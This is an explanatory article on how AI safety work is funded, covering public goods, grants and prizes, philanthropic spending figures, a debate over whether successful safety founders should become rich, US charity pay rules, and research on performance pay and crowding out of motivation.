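# Paying for AI safety: profits, prizes, pledges and other incentives

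## Who pays for AI safety work, and why the market pays too little

AI safety work is research, evaluation, engineering or policy work that aims to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Its funding comes from foundations, governments, customers, investors and frontier companies, the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Who should pay for this work, and how, is an open question because it often produces benefits that nobody can sell.

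Suppose a researcher at a small institute spends two years on a training method that makes any company's language model much harder to trick into helping with a cyberattack. She publishes it, and within months every large developer uses it. The developers owe her nothing, since anyone may use a published method, and the people who would have lost money or data in the attacks never learn that it protected them. Her salary is the same as if the method had failed. An engineer who spends the same two years making one company's model faster improves a product the company sells, so the company has good reason to share the gain with him.

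### Public goods and external harms

A public good is one that its maker cannot stop anyone from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting is the usual example. A published training method is another, because each developer gains from it but would rather someone else had paid for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on using insurers to oversee frontier companies, adds that exploratory research is expensive at the start, before anyone knows whether it will work, and that its results then benefit people who did not pay. Economists usually justify public research grants on these grounds, and the paper argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied for the same reasons.

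The researcher could have earned more by keeping the method secret, or by patenting it and charging a fee, but fewer models would have become safer. Volvo faced a similar choice with the three-point seatbelt and gave the patent away. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for safety work, cites an estimate that the decision saved a million lives but lost Volvo some market share.

An external harm is a cost that falls on people outside a sale. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a woman without her consent, she suffers the harm, though she neither bought nor sold the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this example and explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

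Public goods and external harms need different remedies. External harms weaken a developer's desire for safer models, but the public good problem remains even when that desire is strong. A law that made developers pay for every harm would give them a reason to adopt the researcher's method, but still no reason to pay her for it.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described this to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Each company stays in the race because it reasons that the race will go on without it, and that it may be safer than the others.

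Some of the loss arises even between companies that trade with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then decide how much training to add with their own data, and finally how much to sell. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The provider therefore profits from safety only through the fee, which may capture only part of what safety is worth to the agencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training run costs the provider $10 million and saves the agencies $15 million. If the provider can bargain for half of the saving, it loses $2.5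 million by doing the training, although it and the agencies together would gain $5 million.

The agencies behave differently in the model because one that cuts its accident costs also takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally pushes agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. This suggests that markets do not neglect every kind of safety, but the model covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, for which a particular firm pays. It leaves out catastrophic risks, where most victims would have no contract with anyone involved.

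There is little evidence on the size of the shortfall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic theory and studies of other fields.

### How the money arrives

Push funding is money paid before the work, such as a grant or a salary, which the recipient normally keeps if an honest attempt fails. Pull funding is money promised for a result and paid only on delivery. A push funder bears the cost of failure and has to pick good people in advance. Under pull funding, the worker bears that cost and needs savings or another backer to live on until the result is delivered.

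Outside companies, push funding usually comes as grants. A grantmaker is a person or body that chooses which projects receive philanthropic money, either by inviting proposals or by looking for projects itself. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Applicants to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory kept by the funding platform Manifund, lists an average wait of five days for small grants from BlueDot Impact and a wait of up to three months for some of Coefficient Giving's programmes. An established institute may draw on several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and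 the Survival and Flourishing Fund among those that made commitments to the research organisation FAR.AI in 2025.

Philanthropic money can also take years to reach researchers. A donor can irrevocably give money or shares to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, and recommend grants from it later.

Safety staff at a frontier company earn a salary, and their managers decide what they work on. Staff may also receive equity, or shares in the company, which vest over time, meaning that the employee gradually comes to own them. Under an even four-year vesting schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half the promised shares. A safety researcher's shares gain value when the company does well, whatever her own research has achieved.

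Frontier companies also pay some outside researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners set up a fund of over $10 million for this purpose in late 2023. The fund has given out most of that money, and Manifund describes it as apparently winding down.

When governments fund AI safety work, officials set the topics, choose among applicants and usually take applications on a fixed schedule. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, combines public and private money in its Alignment Project, which is worth over £27 million and whose backers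 include Anthropic, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

Customers pay once there is a product or service to buy. BlueDot Impact suggests that a safety company could sell monitoring tools, model audits or screening for misuse, and sees revenue as a check on whether anyone wants the work. Investors pay before there is any revenue, in exchange for equity in companies whose value they expect to grow.

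Investors can only buy into an organisation that has shares. A nonprofit has no owners, so it has no equity of its own to offer. It can pay good salaries, but any surplus must go back into its purpose. A public benefit corporation can issue shares because it is a for-profit company, but its directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

In August 2023, four people who allocate money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start the research organisation Timaeus. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calculates that an ownership stake bought with that $143,000 would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. No such stake existed, and the valuation is based on the size of a later donation, not on a sale or on any measure of harm prevented.

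Funders can also pay for results after the work is done. In pull funding, they promise the payment beforehand. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier companies, in which independent supervisors and staff from a rival would look for security risks before a model's release. Retroactive funding pays for finished work after someone has judged its value, with or without an earlier promise. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, has used both push and retroactive funding in 2026. Its first grant round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has separately paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

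### How much money there is

The most detailed recent count of philanthropic spending is the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's directory. Its entries for 2025 add up to about $566 million, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. Its projections for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion.

Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice, when one listed funder gives to another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, combines its AI fund with a fund for global catastrophic risks in general; the foundation says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Manifund's grants database, Trace, contains what Manifund calls best guesses for funders that publish little, and relies mostly on AI to label each grant by cause.

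The 2026 total is even less certain, because it consists largely of plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks of all kinds. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that starts from $130 million of grants, for which the foundation had published no list of recipients by November. The figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, depends heavily on the method used. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) doubled the half-year growth in Longview's reported giving, which gives about $354 million for 2026. The November edition uses $200 million, a figure from hiring material that Longview has since taken down.

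All of this is philanthropy, and the count leaves out the salaries of safety staff at frontier companies, most government programmes, and sales of safety products. It also leaves out gifts in kind, such as computing time that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised to British safety and security research and values at $250 million over five years.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, 14 times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 through 2024. The investment figure includes many kinds of AI companies besides frontier developers. BlueDot Impact uses a narrower measure, venture capital, which it puts at about $190 billion for 2025. The AI Safety Research Fund, a nonprofit, projected that funding for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, would reach at least $360 billion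 by the end of 2025. It compared this with $110 million to $130 million a year for safety and calculated a ratio of 2,800 to 1.

| Money for AI development, 2025 | Money for AI safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $190 billion, venture capital (BlueDot Impact) | $566 million (sum of Manifund's entries) | about 340 to 1 |
| $285.9 billion, US private investment (Stanford HAI) | $566 million | about 500 to 1 |
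| $360 billion, projected capabilities funding (AI Safety Research Fund) | $566 million | about 640 to 1 |
| $360 billion, same projection | $110–130 million (same fund) | 2,800 to 1, as published |

Only the last ratio is published; the others were calculated by dividing one figure by another. The result depends more on the choice of safety figure, which changes it by a factor of more than four, than on the choice of development figure, which changes it by a factor of less than two. The 2,800 to 1 ratio comes from a fundraising document written to show a gap. People in the field sometimes use 1,000 to 1, which is a rough comparison of hundreds of billions with hundreds of millions. A few hundred to one is the better estimate for philanthropy in 2025. Including the companies' own safety teams would lower it by an unknown amount.

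### Three separate questions

A ratio cannot show how much safety work would be enough. People who argue about pay often conflate that question with whether pay should depend on results and whether donors or customers should pay.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US agencies generally assign to one statistical life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, provided the spending works. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and the effect of the money. Gilson reports that the best level of spending was slightly above 8 per cent of GDP,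 but in about a third of the cases it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money achieved nothing. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, is justified. Even a much smaller sum would far exceed present budgets. The calculation supports spending more in total, but not necessarily raising pay, since a funder could spend the money on more researchers or more computing.

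The amount of pay is also separate from whether it depends on results. The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes depend on results but are modest, while a large salary doesn't depend on results. Linking pay to results requires someone who can recognise a good result and an agreement on when to judge it. This is easier for an inspection, which either took place or did not, than for a theory whose value may take years to become clear.

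Donors and customers can both pay for safety work after it is delivered, but a customer pays to protect its own business and has no need to pay for a method that is already free. Because a donor can also pay to protect strangers, it could reward the researcher whose method every company now uses, either with a better salary before the method is shown to work or with a prize afterward.

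## Should successful safety work make people rich?

A donor who wants to reward that researcher must also decide how much to give her. Some people in the field believe that very successful safety work should make its creators rich, as founding a successful company does. They argue that the prospect of wealth draws capable people into risky and demanding work, that pay can track how much each person contributed, and that people who have succeeded once will spend their money well on the next projects. If they don't reinvest the money, large rewards leave less for research.

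The least disputed premise is that the chance of getting rich helps to recruit people. In an invented example, an engineer can found a safety charity on a salary of $200,000 a year, or a safety company with a 5 per cent chance of leaving her a stake worth $50 million. She will probably get nothing from the stake, but it is worth $2.5 million on average, while the charity offers no comparable prize. Carol N and Austin (2026) apply the same reasoning to staff in *Don't default to nonprofit*. A company can pay people partly in equity and match market salaries with less scrutiny, which they think helps it hire well.

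But large rewards partly compensate people for taking risks, and a grant already removes some of that risk. The prospect of wealth also draws people towards work that sells, and in some experiments outside AI, paying people has made them less willing to do a task for its own sake.

### Equity and credit

Austin Chen of Manifund, who co-wrote *Don't default to nonprofit*, debated large rewards with Ben Stewart in its comments on 18 and 19 July 2026. Stewart was then an AI programme officer at Longview but wrote in a personal capacity. Both had an interest in the outcome, because Chen was starting an incubator for new projects and Stewart's job was to investigate grants.

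Chen argued that companies divide credit among individuals much better than nonprofits do. His examples were Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who are far richer than their typical employees. The founder of a successful nonprofit, by contrast, has to hope that a grantmaker recognises the success. Chen wanted founders to have more leverage over funders.

He also thought that the lack of clear credit harms the whole field. Two organisations may both claim the same achievement, and people settle who was responsible through reputation and informal negotiation. He thought this works at the field's current size but would not if the field grew a hundredfold. Equity has an advantage here, because the shares in a company always add up to 100 per cent. If a training programme and a research institute each take full credit for the same researcher's discovery, nothing forces them to divide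 it.

Stewart disputed the credit premise, replying that it is hard to tell who caused an organisation's success, whether or not it makes a profit. Chief executives may earn very large sums because they have influence over their own boards, because few people compete for such jobs, or because they are paid in shares that have risen sharply. He expected that many senior engineers at companies such as NVIDIA and SpaceX had contributed much more than the chief executive for a tiny fraction of the pay. Founders and early investors usually divide most of a company's shares before anyone knows who will contribute most. If a founder holds 40 per cent and an engineer who solves the crucial problem in year five holds 0.1 per cent, a sale for $1 billion brings the founder $400 million and the engineer $1 million, however important the engineer's solution was.

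Stewart accepted that pay reflects how much a board values an executive, and that a fall in the share price when an executive leaves is good evidence of how much investors value that person. But both judgements are mostly about profit, so he rejected the idea that equity removes the need for a grantmaker's opinion. In his view, equity replaces the grantmaker's opinion with that of a board, which has less freedom and less reason than a philanthropic funder to care about the good the work does.

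Stewart's objection goes beyond executive pay. Profit and social benefit may rise together across most organisations, but those that make large fortunes may not be the ones that do the most good, because a founder who wants exceptional results on either aim usually has to put it first. A company that sells software for monitoring AI systems might earn most by adding features for large banks, but reduce harm most by giving a simpler tool to hospitals. Stewart allowed for exceptions, but he expected most successful organisations to do well on one aim and only moderately on the other.

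Chen conceded that the biggest companies are not necessarily the most beneficial. He proposed that large philanthropic funders act as final buyers, paying retroactively for the good a company had done. New organisations would be companies by default, and investors would back them early in the hope of a share of those later payments. A company's income would then depend on its social benefit as well as on what customers wanted. Chen acknowledged that the final buyers would need teams of skilled grantmakers to work out what had happened and how to count it. Grantmakers would therefore still decide how much an achievement was worth, and shareholders would split the payment according to their equity.

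Chen's other reason for trusting markets was that venture capital already handles about a hundred times as much money as AI safety philanthropy. Stewart replied by roughly calculating how much each moves per employee per year. He put venture capital at $4 million to $8 million, using an estimate from an AI model, and Coefficient Giving at about $5.9 million, assuming $1 billion in grants and 170 staff. If these figures are right, venture capital moves more money mainly because it employs more people, and philanthropy could grow by hiring. The comparison doesn't show which group chooses better projects.

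### Successful people as funders

Founders who sell a technology company often invest in and advise the next generation of companies. Chen wanted something similar to happen in AI safety, and he thought it was a loss that Joey Savoie had not become rich. Savoie created Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, and later founded Elevate, which advises donors. He can influence where other people's money goes, but he has to persuade them each time, whereas with his own fortune he could fund what he thought best.

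Persuading funders can take a long time. When Chen was recently raising money for two of his own projects, one funder would ask why another wasn't paying, the other would ask the same about the first, and the delay lasted weeks or months. A wealthy founder could end such a stalemate by paying for the project. Independent money is also useful because some ideas that every established grantmaker dislikes will be good.

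Stewart had himself gone through Charity Entrepreneurship, according to Longview's staff profile *Ben Stewart*. He was reluctant to discuss one person's finances, but was fairly confident that Savoie had influenced far more money through his organisations than he could have expected to earn and donate by founding a company. Neither man gave figures. Even if Stewart is right, influence over a larger sum may be worth less to Savoie than full control of a smaller one.

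Stewart's main reply to the reinvestment premise was that wealth is weak evidence of judgement. He decides whom to trust by how well they think, their character and their record, and considers their income nearly irrelevant. He also expected philanthropic money to become so plentiful that one founder's fortune would make little difference. He agreed that people who succeed should gain influence over later grants, but a funder can give them a grantmaking budget without making them rich.

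The history of AI safety funding partly supports Chen. Carol N and Austin point out that the field has its current funding because people such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started companies. But Moskovitz did not make his fortune from safety work, and most of his giving goes through professional grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. His example shows that rich people can fund safety research, though it provides little evidence that people who succeed in safety research would be good at choosing what to fund.

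Many rich people find it difficult to give their money away. In Chen's *podcast austin and oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong describes busy entrepreneurs who look for someone to do it for them but find nobody they trust with most of their wealth. An employee who diverted even 5 per cent of a large fortune would cost the owner many millions. The results of philanthropy are also harder to measure than sales, so the owner can't easily tell whether the employee is doing well. Habryka also doubts professional grantmakers, because he thinks people who only make grants lose touch with the work. That is a reason to give people who have built projects themselves more say over funding, though they could have that say without being rich.

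### What a US charity can pay

American charities can pay high salaries, within limits. According to *Intermediate sanctions*, a guide from the IRS, the US tax authority, pay is reasonable if a similar organisation would pay as much for similar services in similar circumstances. Pay here includes bonuses, severance, deferred pay and most benefits as well as salary. A charity's board may use pay at ordinary companies and other charities as evidence. The charity could therefore give a founder a bonus after an important result, as long as the whole package remained reasonable.

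Anything above that level is an excess benefit. Suppose a charity pays its founder $3 million for a job worth $2 million. The founder must return the extra $1 million and pay a tax of 25 per cent of it, or $250,000. If she doesn't return it in time, the IRS imposes a further tax of 200 per cent, or $2 million. Managers who knowingly and wilfully approved the payment may owe 10 per cent of the excess, up to $20,000, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intermediate Sanctions*. In appropriate cases, the IRS can also propose to withdraw the charity's tax exemption, as its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* explains.

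Withdrawing a charity's tax exemption used to be the main threat, and it was too drastic to use often. According to Lorman (2018), a training company, Congress created the taxes after a scandal over the pay of William Aramony, president of United Way of America, when the IRS was unwilling to end the charity's exemption. The taxes apply to insiders with substantial influence over a charity, which normally includes a founder who runs it. They do not normally apply to an independent researcher who wins a prize from a charity, so they are less of an obstacle to large prizes than to large salaries for founders.

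A charity cannot issue shares, even in small amounts, because US law exempts it from tax on the condition that none of its net earnings go to private shareholders or other insiders. In return, donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. Carol N and Austin calculate that, at a tax rate of 37 per cent, this lets a donor give 59 per cent more, because the donor can give a whole dollar instead of the 63 cents that would be left after tax.

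Chen asked whether the founder of a charity that spends $100 million a year could take a proportionally larger salary. Stewart thought that reasonable pay should rise with a charity's size, and cited about $1.7 million a year for the head of the Gates Foundation. That matches the foundation's tax filing for 2023. ProPublica's *Gates Foundation*, a collection of these filings, shows that the chief executive, Mark Suzman, received $1,833,079 in 2024 plus $578,254 in other compensation, or about $2.4 million.

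The foundation spent $7.7 billion that year, 77 times as much as Chen's imagined charity. If pay were proportional to spending, the head of the smaller charity would earn about $31,000, based on Suzman's package. Charities do not set pay this way. Pay does not always follow rank either. In 2018, three other employees, including the directors for China and Nigeria, earned more than the foundation's chief executive. The filings contain no explanation, though the cost of posting staff abroad may be part of the reason.

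The Gates Foundation is only a rough guide to the legal limit because it is a private foundation. The excess benefit taxes apply to public charities, as Roady explains in *Intermediate Sanctions (Portfolio 476)*, and private foundations have their own rules against overpaying insiders. Suzman's package shows that a nonprofit career can make someone well off, though he would need about 21 years at that rate to receive the $50 million that the engineer might get from her company. Stewart concluded that the real disagreement is over whether nonprofit founders should earn more than a few million dollars a year, which is harder to defend than protecting them from poor pay.

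### Whether the field undervalues founders

Some founders of AI safety organisations argue that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who build organisations. A founder can add far more than one researcher's work by recruiting, training and employing dozens of people. But research jobs tend to bring more prestige, higher pay and better access to advisers, so a talented person who could do either has reason to choose research.

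Temperament may widen the gap, because people who worry about AI disasters are often sceptical and cautious, whereas starting an organisation requires taking risks and winning over investors. While frontier companies were growing two- or threefold a year, grantmakers also sometimes held young safety organisations back for fear that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field.

The clearest evidence comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and those from prospective researchers 1.8-fold, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, after three years there would be almost six times as many applicants but only about twice as many working researchers. A shortage of founders could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of money or of good enough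 applicants.

More founders also may not help. Good research ideas may be scarcer than organisations, and the best founders may succeed without special treatment. Advocates for founders reply that plenty of research programmes could absorb more people and that strict selection can protect quality. Many of these advocates are founders themselves and would benefit from higher status.

Even if they are right, the remedies they propose wouldn't make anyone rich. Most are interviews, career advice, incubators and grants for new organisations, which would make founding one easier and more respectable. Chen's case for wealth also depends on the claim that founders should be able to act without asking a funder.

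### Whether rescuers deserve a share

The argument from desert is about fairness, so it does not depend on whether large rewards improve later work. It seems unfair for someone who creates a great benefit for others to receive almost none of it. Preventing a disaster is an enormous benefit, so someone who does it deserves part of what she saved. Stewart, despite his doubts about executive pay, agreed that "in a just world, successful impact should be rewarded handsomely". But "handsomely" is not a specific percentage, and a percentage is hard to work out when many people helped.

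The three-point seatbelt is a real case of this kind. At $10 million per life, the figure Jones took from US agencies, the million lives the belt may have saved are worth $10 trillion, and one-thousandth of that is $10 billion. The engineer who designed the belt has a claim, but so do the Volvo managers who gave the patent away, the researchers who showed that belts worked, and the hundreds of campaigners, officials and lawmakers who got drivers to wear them. Several of these groups can truthfully say that much of the benefit depended on them, because the laws would have saved fewer people without the design, and many drivers wouldn't have worn their belts if the law hadn't required it.

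Crediting each person with the value that would have been lost without them can give too much or too little. Suppose a safeguard is worth $100 million and needs one theorist and one engineer. If either had stayed away, the whole $100 million would have been lost, so each can claim all of it and their claims total $200 million. If a second engineer could have done the same job, losing either engineer would have changed nothing, so by this test neither engineer deserves anything, even though the safeguard needs one of them.

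The Shapley value, a method from the mathematics of cooperation, avoids both results. It is calculated by going through every order in which the people could join, one at a time, and crediting each increase in value to the person whose arrival caused it. Each person's share is their average credit across all the orders. With one theorist and two engineers there are six orders. The theorist completes the safeguard in four of them and each engineer in one, so the theorist gets about $67 million and each engineer about $17 million. Before rounding, the shares add up to $100 million.

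The method requires knowing what every possible group would have achieved. Three people can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 300 people can form 2<sup>300</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those groups never existed. If a safeguard prevents an AI disaster, there may also be no equivalent of crash statistics to show how much harm it prevented. An equal split of $300 million would give each of the 300 people $1 million without any of these calculations, but it would pay someone who joined for the last week as much as the person who had the idea.

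Luck also weakens the link between results and what people deserve. If two researchers spend five years on equally promising ideas and only one idea works, the successful researcher has produced more but may not have been more skilled or dedicated. A prize for results would give the other researcher nothing. Someone who thinks people deserve to be rewarded for effort and good judgement has reason to prefer paying both a generous salary.

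Maritime law is a partial precedent for paying rescuers a share. Volunteers who save a ship in danger can claim a reward that depends partly on the value of the ship and its cargo. The ship's own crew normally can't, because protecting the ship is already their job. Safety staff at a frontier company are more like the crew, since their employer pays them to reduce dangers that its own products create. An outside researcher whose method the company uses for free is more like a volunteer, and has a stronger claim to a share.

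## What money does to motivation

Even if a rescuer deserves a share, a funder still has to ask what paying her would change. Pay can affect how hard people work, who applies, and which parts of the job they focus on when their employer can measure only some of them. A higher salary might not change how hard a researcher works but still attract better applicants for the next vacancy. A bonus for each published paper might lead researchers to publish more and check their work less.

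In the 1990s Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, stopped paying its fitters by the hour and began paying them for each windscreen. The economist Edward Lazear found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) that output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the rise came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the company attracting and keeping faster fitters. Careless work was less of a danger because Safelite knew who had fitted each windscreen and made that person replace a faulty one without pay. A funder can't easily do the same with a safety argument whose flaw is found ten years later.

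### When payment makes people try less

Crowding out happens when paying people to do something makes them less willing to do it for its own sake. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci let college students play with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session he paid some of them for solving it. In the third nobody was paid, and the students who had been paid earlier spent less time on the puzzle than the others. One explanation is that people infer their motives from what they do, so a student who has solved puzzles for money concludes that money was the reason.

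Deci measured interest after the payments stopped, while *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) tested performance with the money still on offer. At the University of Haifa, 160 students took a 50-question test and received 60 shekels for attending. A quarter got nothing more, and the others also earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. At the lowest rate, a perfect score added only 5 shekels. In a separate experiment, pairs of teenagers went door to door collecting for charity, with 30 pairs in each group. All of them heard how important the collection was. One group also expected a payment worth 1 per cent of what they raised, and another expected 10 per cent.

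| Task | No payment | Small payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, average correct answers | 28.4 | 23.1 (0.1 shekel each) | 34.7 (1 shekel), 34.1 (3 shekels) |
| Collection, average per pair | 239 shekels | 154 shekels (1 per cent) | 219 shekels (10 per cent) |

In both experiments, people did worse for a small payment than for none. Larger payments improved test results, but even collectors paid 10 per cent raised no more than those given only an appeal to the cause.

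It is not firmly established that small payments do harm. If they made no difference, gaps this large would still occur by chance in roughly one experiment in ten. Much of the fall in test results came from students who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students on the lowest rate got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 who earned nothing per answer, and without these students the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Among the charity collectors, however, even the ten best pairs paid 1 per cent raised only 316 shekels on average, compared with 439 for the ten best unpaid pairs.

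Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave, and could offer that person a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, although students who got nothing per answer had done better than those who got that amount. People who design bonuses may also wrongly expect a small payment to improve performance.

The experiments give little reason to fear high salaries in AI safety. Most researchers are already paid for the work, so a pay rise is more like increasing a small payment than introducing one. Token payments for work that people now do as a favour are more worrying. A researcher who earns $200,000 a year might gladly spend a weekend looking for flaws in a colleague's evaluation, but see it as badly paid work if offered $50.

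### The dispute over crowding out

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Most compared how long rewarded and unrewarded people kept doing a task in their free time after the rewards had ended. Rewards for working on a task reduced this time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.40 would put a typical rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of the unrewarded group. Praise increased free-time work by 0.33 standard deviations.

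The main critics, Cameron, Banko and Pierce, reanalysed the literature in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) and concluded that rewards do no general harm. They did find harm on interesting tasks when people expected a tangible reward that depended only loosely on how well they did. When the reward depended closely on performance, interest stayed the same or rose. Deci, Ryan and Koestner replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001) that the new analysis seemed to repeat errors from the critics' earlier ones.

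The two sides therefore disagree most about rewards for good performance, the kind that a funder of prizes or bonuses would offer. A salary is harder to classify because it is tangible and expected, yet depends only loosely on the quality of any one piece of research. But Gneezy and Rustichini, reviewing the early experiments, describe no loss of interest among people who received a fixed sum regardless of performance.

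The participants and tasks were also far removed from AI research. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, almost all of the experiments used simple activities such as puzzles or drawing, often with young children. A child who stops drawing after a reward ends gives up only a few minutes of play, whereas a safety researcher whose grant ends may have to find another job, however much she enjoys the work. None of these experiments can show whether people who have spent five years on a very high salary become less willing to take a useful job at a lower one, which is what a test of crowding out in careers would need to measure.

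Gneezy explains in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* that an incentive can work at first and still weaken people's own motives, which matters once the payments end. If a funder paid bonuses for reporting dangerous model behaviour for a year and then ran out of money, it might receive fewer reports afterwards than before the bonuses began.

Payment may do little to improve performance, even where it does no harm. *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combined 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies, covering school grades, blood donation, games and ordinary work. After correction for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, incentives had almost no average effect in field experiments. In laboratory experiments, the correlation between incentives and performance was 0.07, so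 incentives accounted for about half of 1 per cent of the variation in performance. But an average near zero can include both good and bad schemes, and the gain at Safelite was large. The studies also tested incentives for particular tasks, so they provide little evidence about how much to pay someone for a job as a whole.

Payment also seems to suit some kinds of performance better than others. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled results from more than 200,000 people at school, at work and in physical activities. Incentives better predicted how much people produced, while enjoyment of the task better predicted how well they did it. The link with enjoyment is a correlation, and people may enjoy tasks because they are good at them. Still, AI safety needs good research more than it needs many papers, so a funder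 has reason to protect researchers' interest in their work.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

A bonus that covers only part of a researcher's job can lead her to do worse work, even if she stays just as enthusiastic. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used this idea to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure some of the output and their staff would respond to a bonus. In their model, a worker divides limited time and attention among several tasks. A bonus for one task may make her work harder overall, but it also draws her away from the others.

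Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She divides her time between improving a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of how often it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and checking whether the gains are real, since the model may only have learned to recognise the test questions. Her funder can see the score but not the checking. An unchecked gain is worthless, so let the value of her week be the hours spent on the score multiplied by the hours spent checking.

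On a fixed salary she has no financial reason to prefer either task, so she splits her time as the funder asks. Twenty hours on each gives a value of 400. Now the funder adds a bonus for every point gained on the benchmark. Checking is just as tiring but earns her nothing extra, so a researcher who cares only about pay and effort stops doing it. Even if she now works 50 hours, the value of her week is 50 times zero, which is zero. The funder pays more and would have done better without the bonus.

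Usually a bonus displaces only some of the unmeasured work. A simplified form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate, *b*, is then:

*b* = (*V* − *dW*) / (1 + *n*)

*V* is the value to the funder of an extra hour on the measured task, *W* is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. The term *n* combines the noise in the measurement, the worker's dislike of risk, and how quickly extra work becomes a burden. The bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisy, because noise makes the worker's income depend partly on luck.

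If an extra hour is worth $100 when spent on the score and $200 when spent on checking, and each hour on the score displaces half an hour of checking, the top of the formula is $100 minus $100, so the best bonus is zero even if the funder can measure the score perfectly. If each hour displaces only a quarter of an hour of checking, the top becomes $50, and with *n* equal to 1 the best bonus is $25 an hour. In some jobs, doing one task makes the other easier. If work on the score made checking easier, *d* would be negative and the funder should pay a larger bonus.

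Most scientists don't want to publish false results, so a small bonus would not stop them from checking their work. The more a researcher cares about being right, the more safely her funder can reward what it can measure. Crowding out would therefore do extra damage, because a bonus that weakened her concern for the truth would give her less reason to do the work her funder doesn't measure, such as checking.

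Holmstrom and Milgrom developed their argument partly from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not cover. Some teachers cheated to raise scores. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

Pay in other industries is broadly consistent with the model. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when they found each person's sales hard to measure. In fast food, a franchise owner typically kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit bonus. The franchise owner also gains or loses from the restaurant's long-term value, so she has a reason not to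 neglect it to raise this month's sales. These patterns don't come from experiments, and other differences between the firms could explain some of them.

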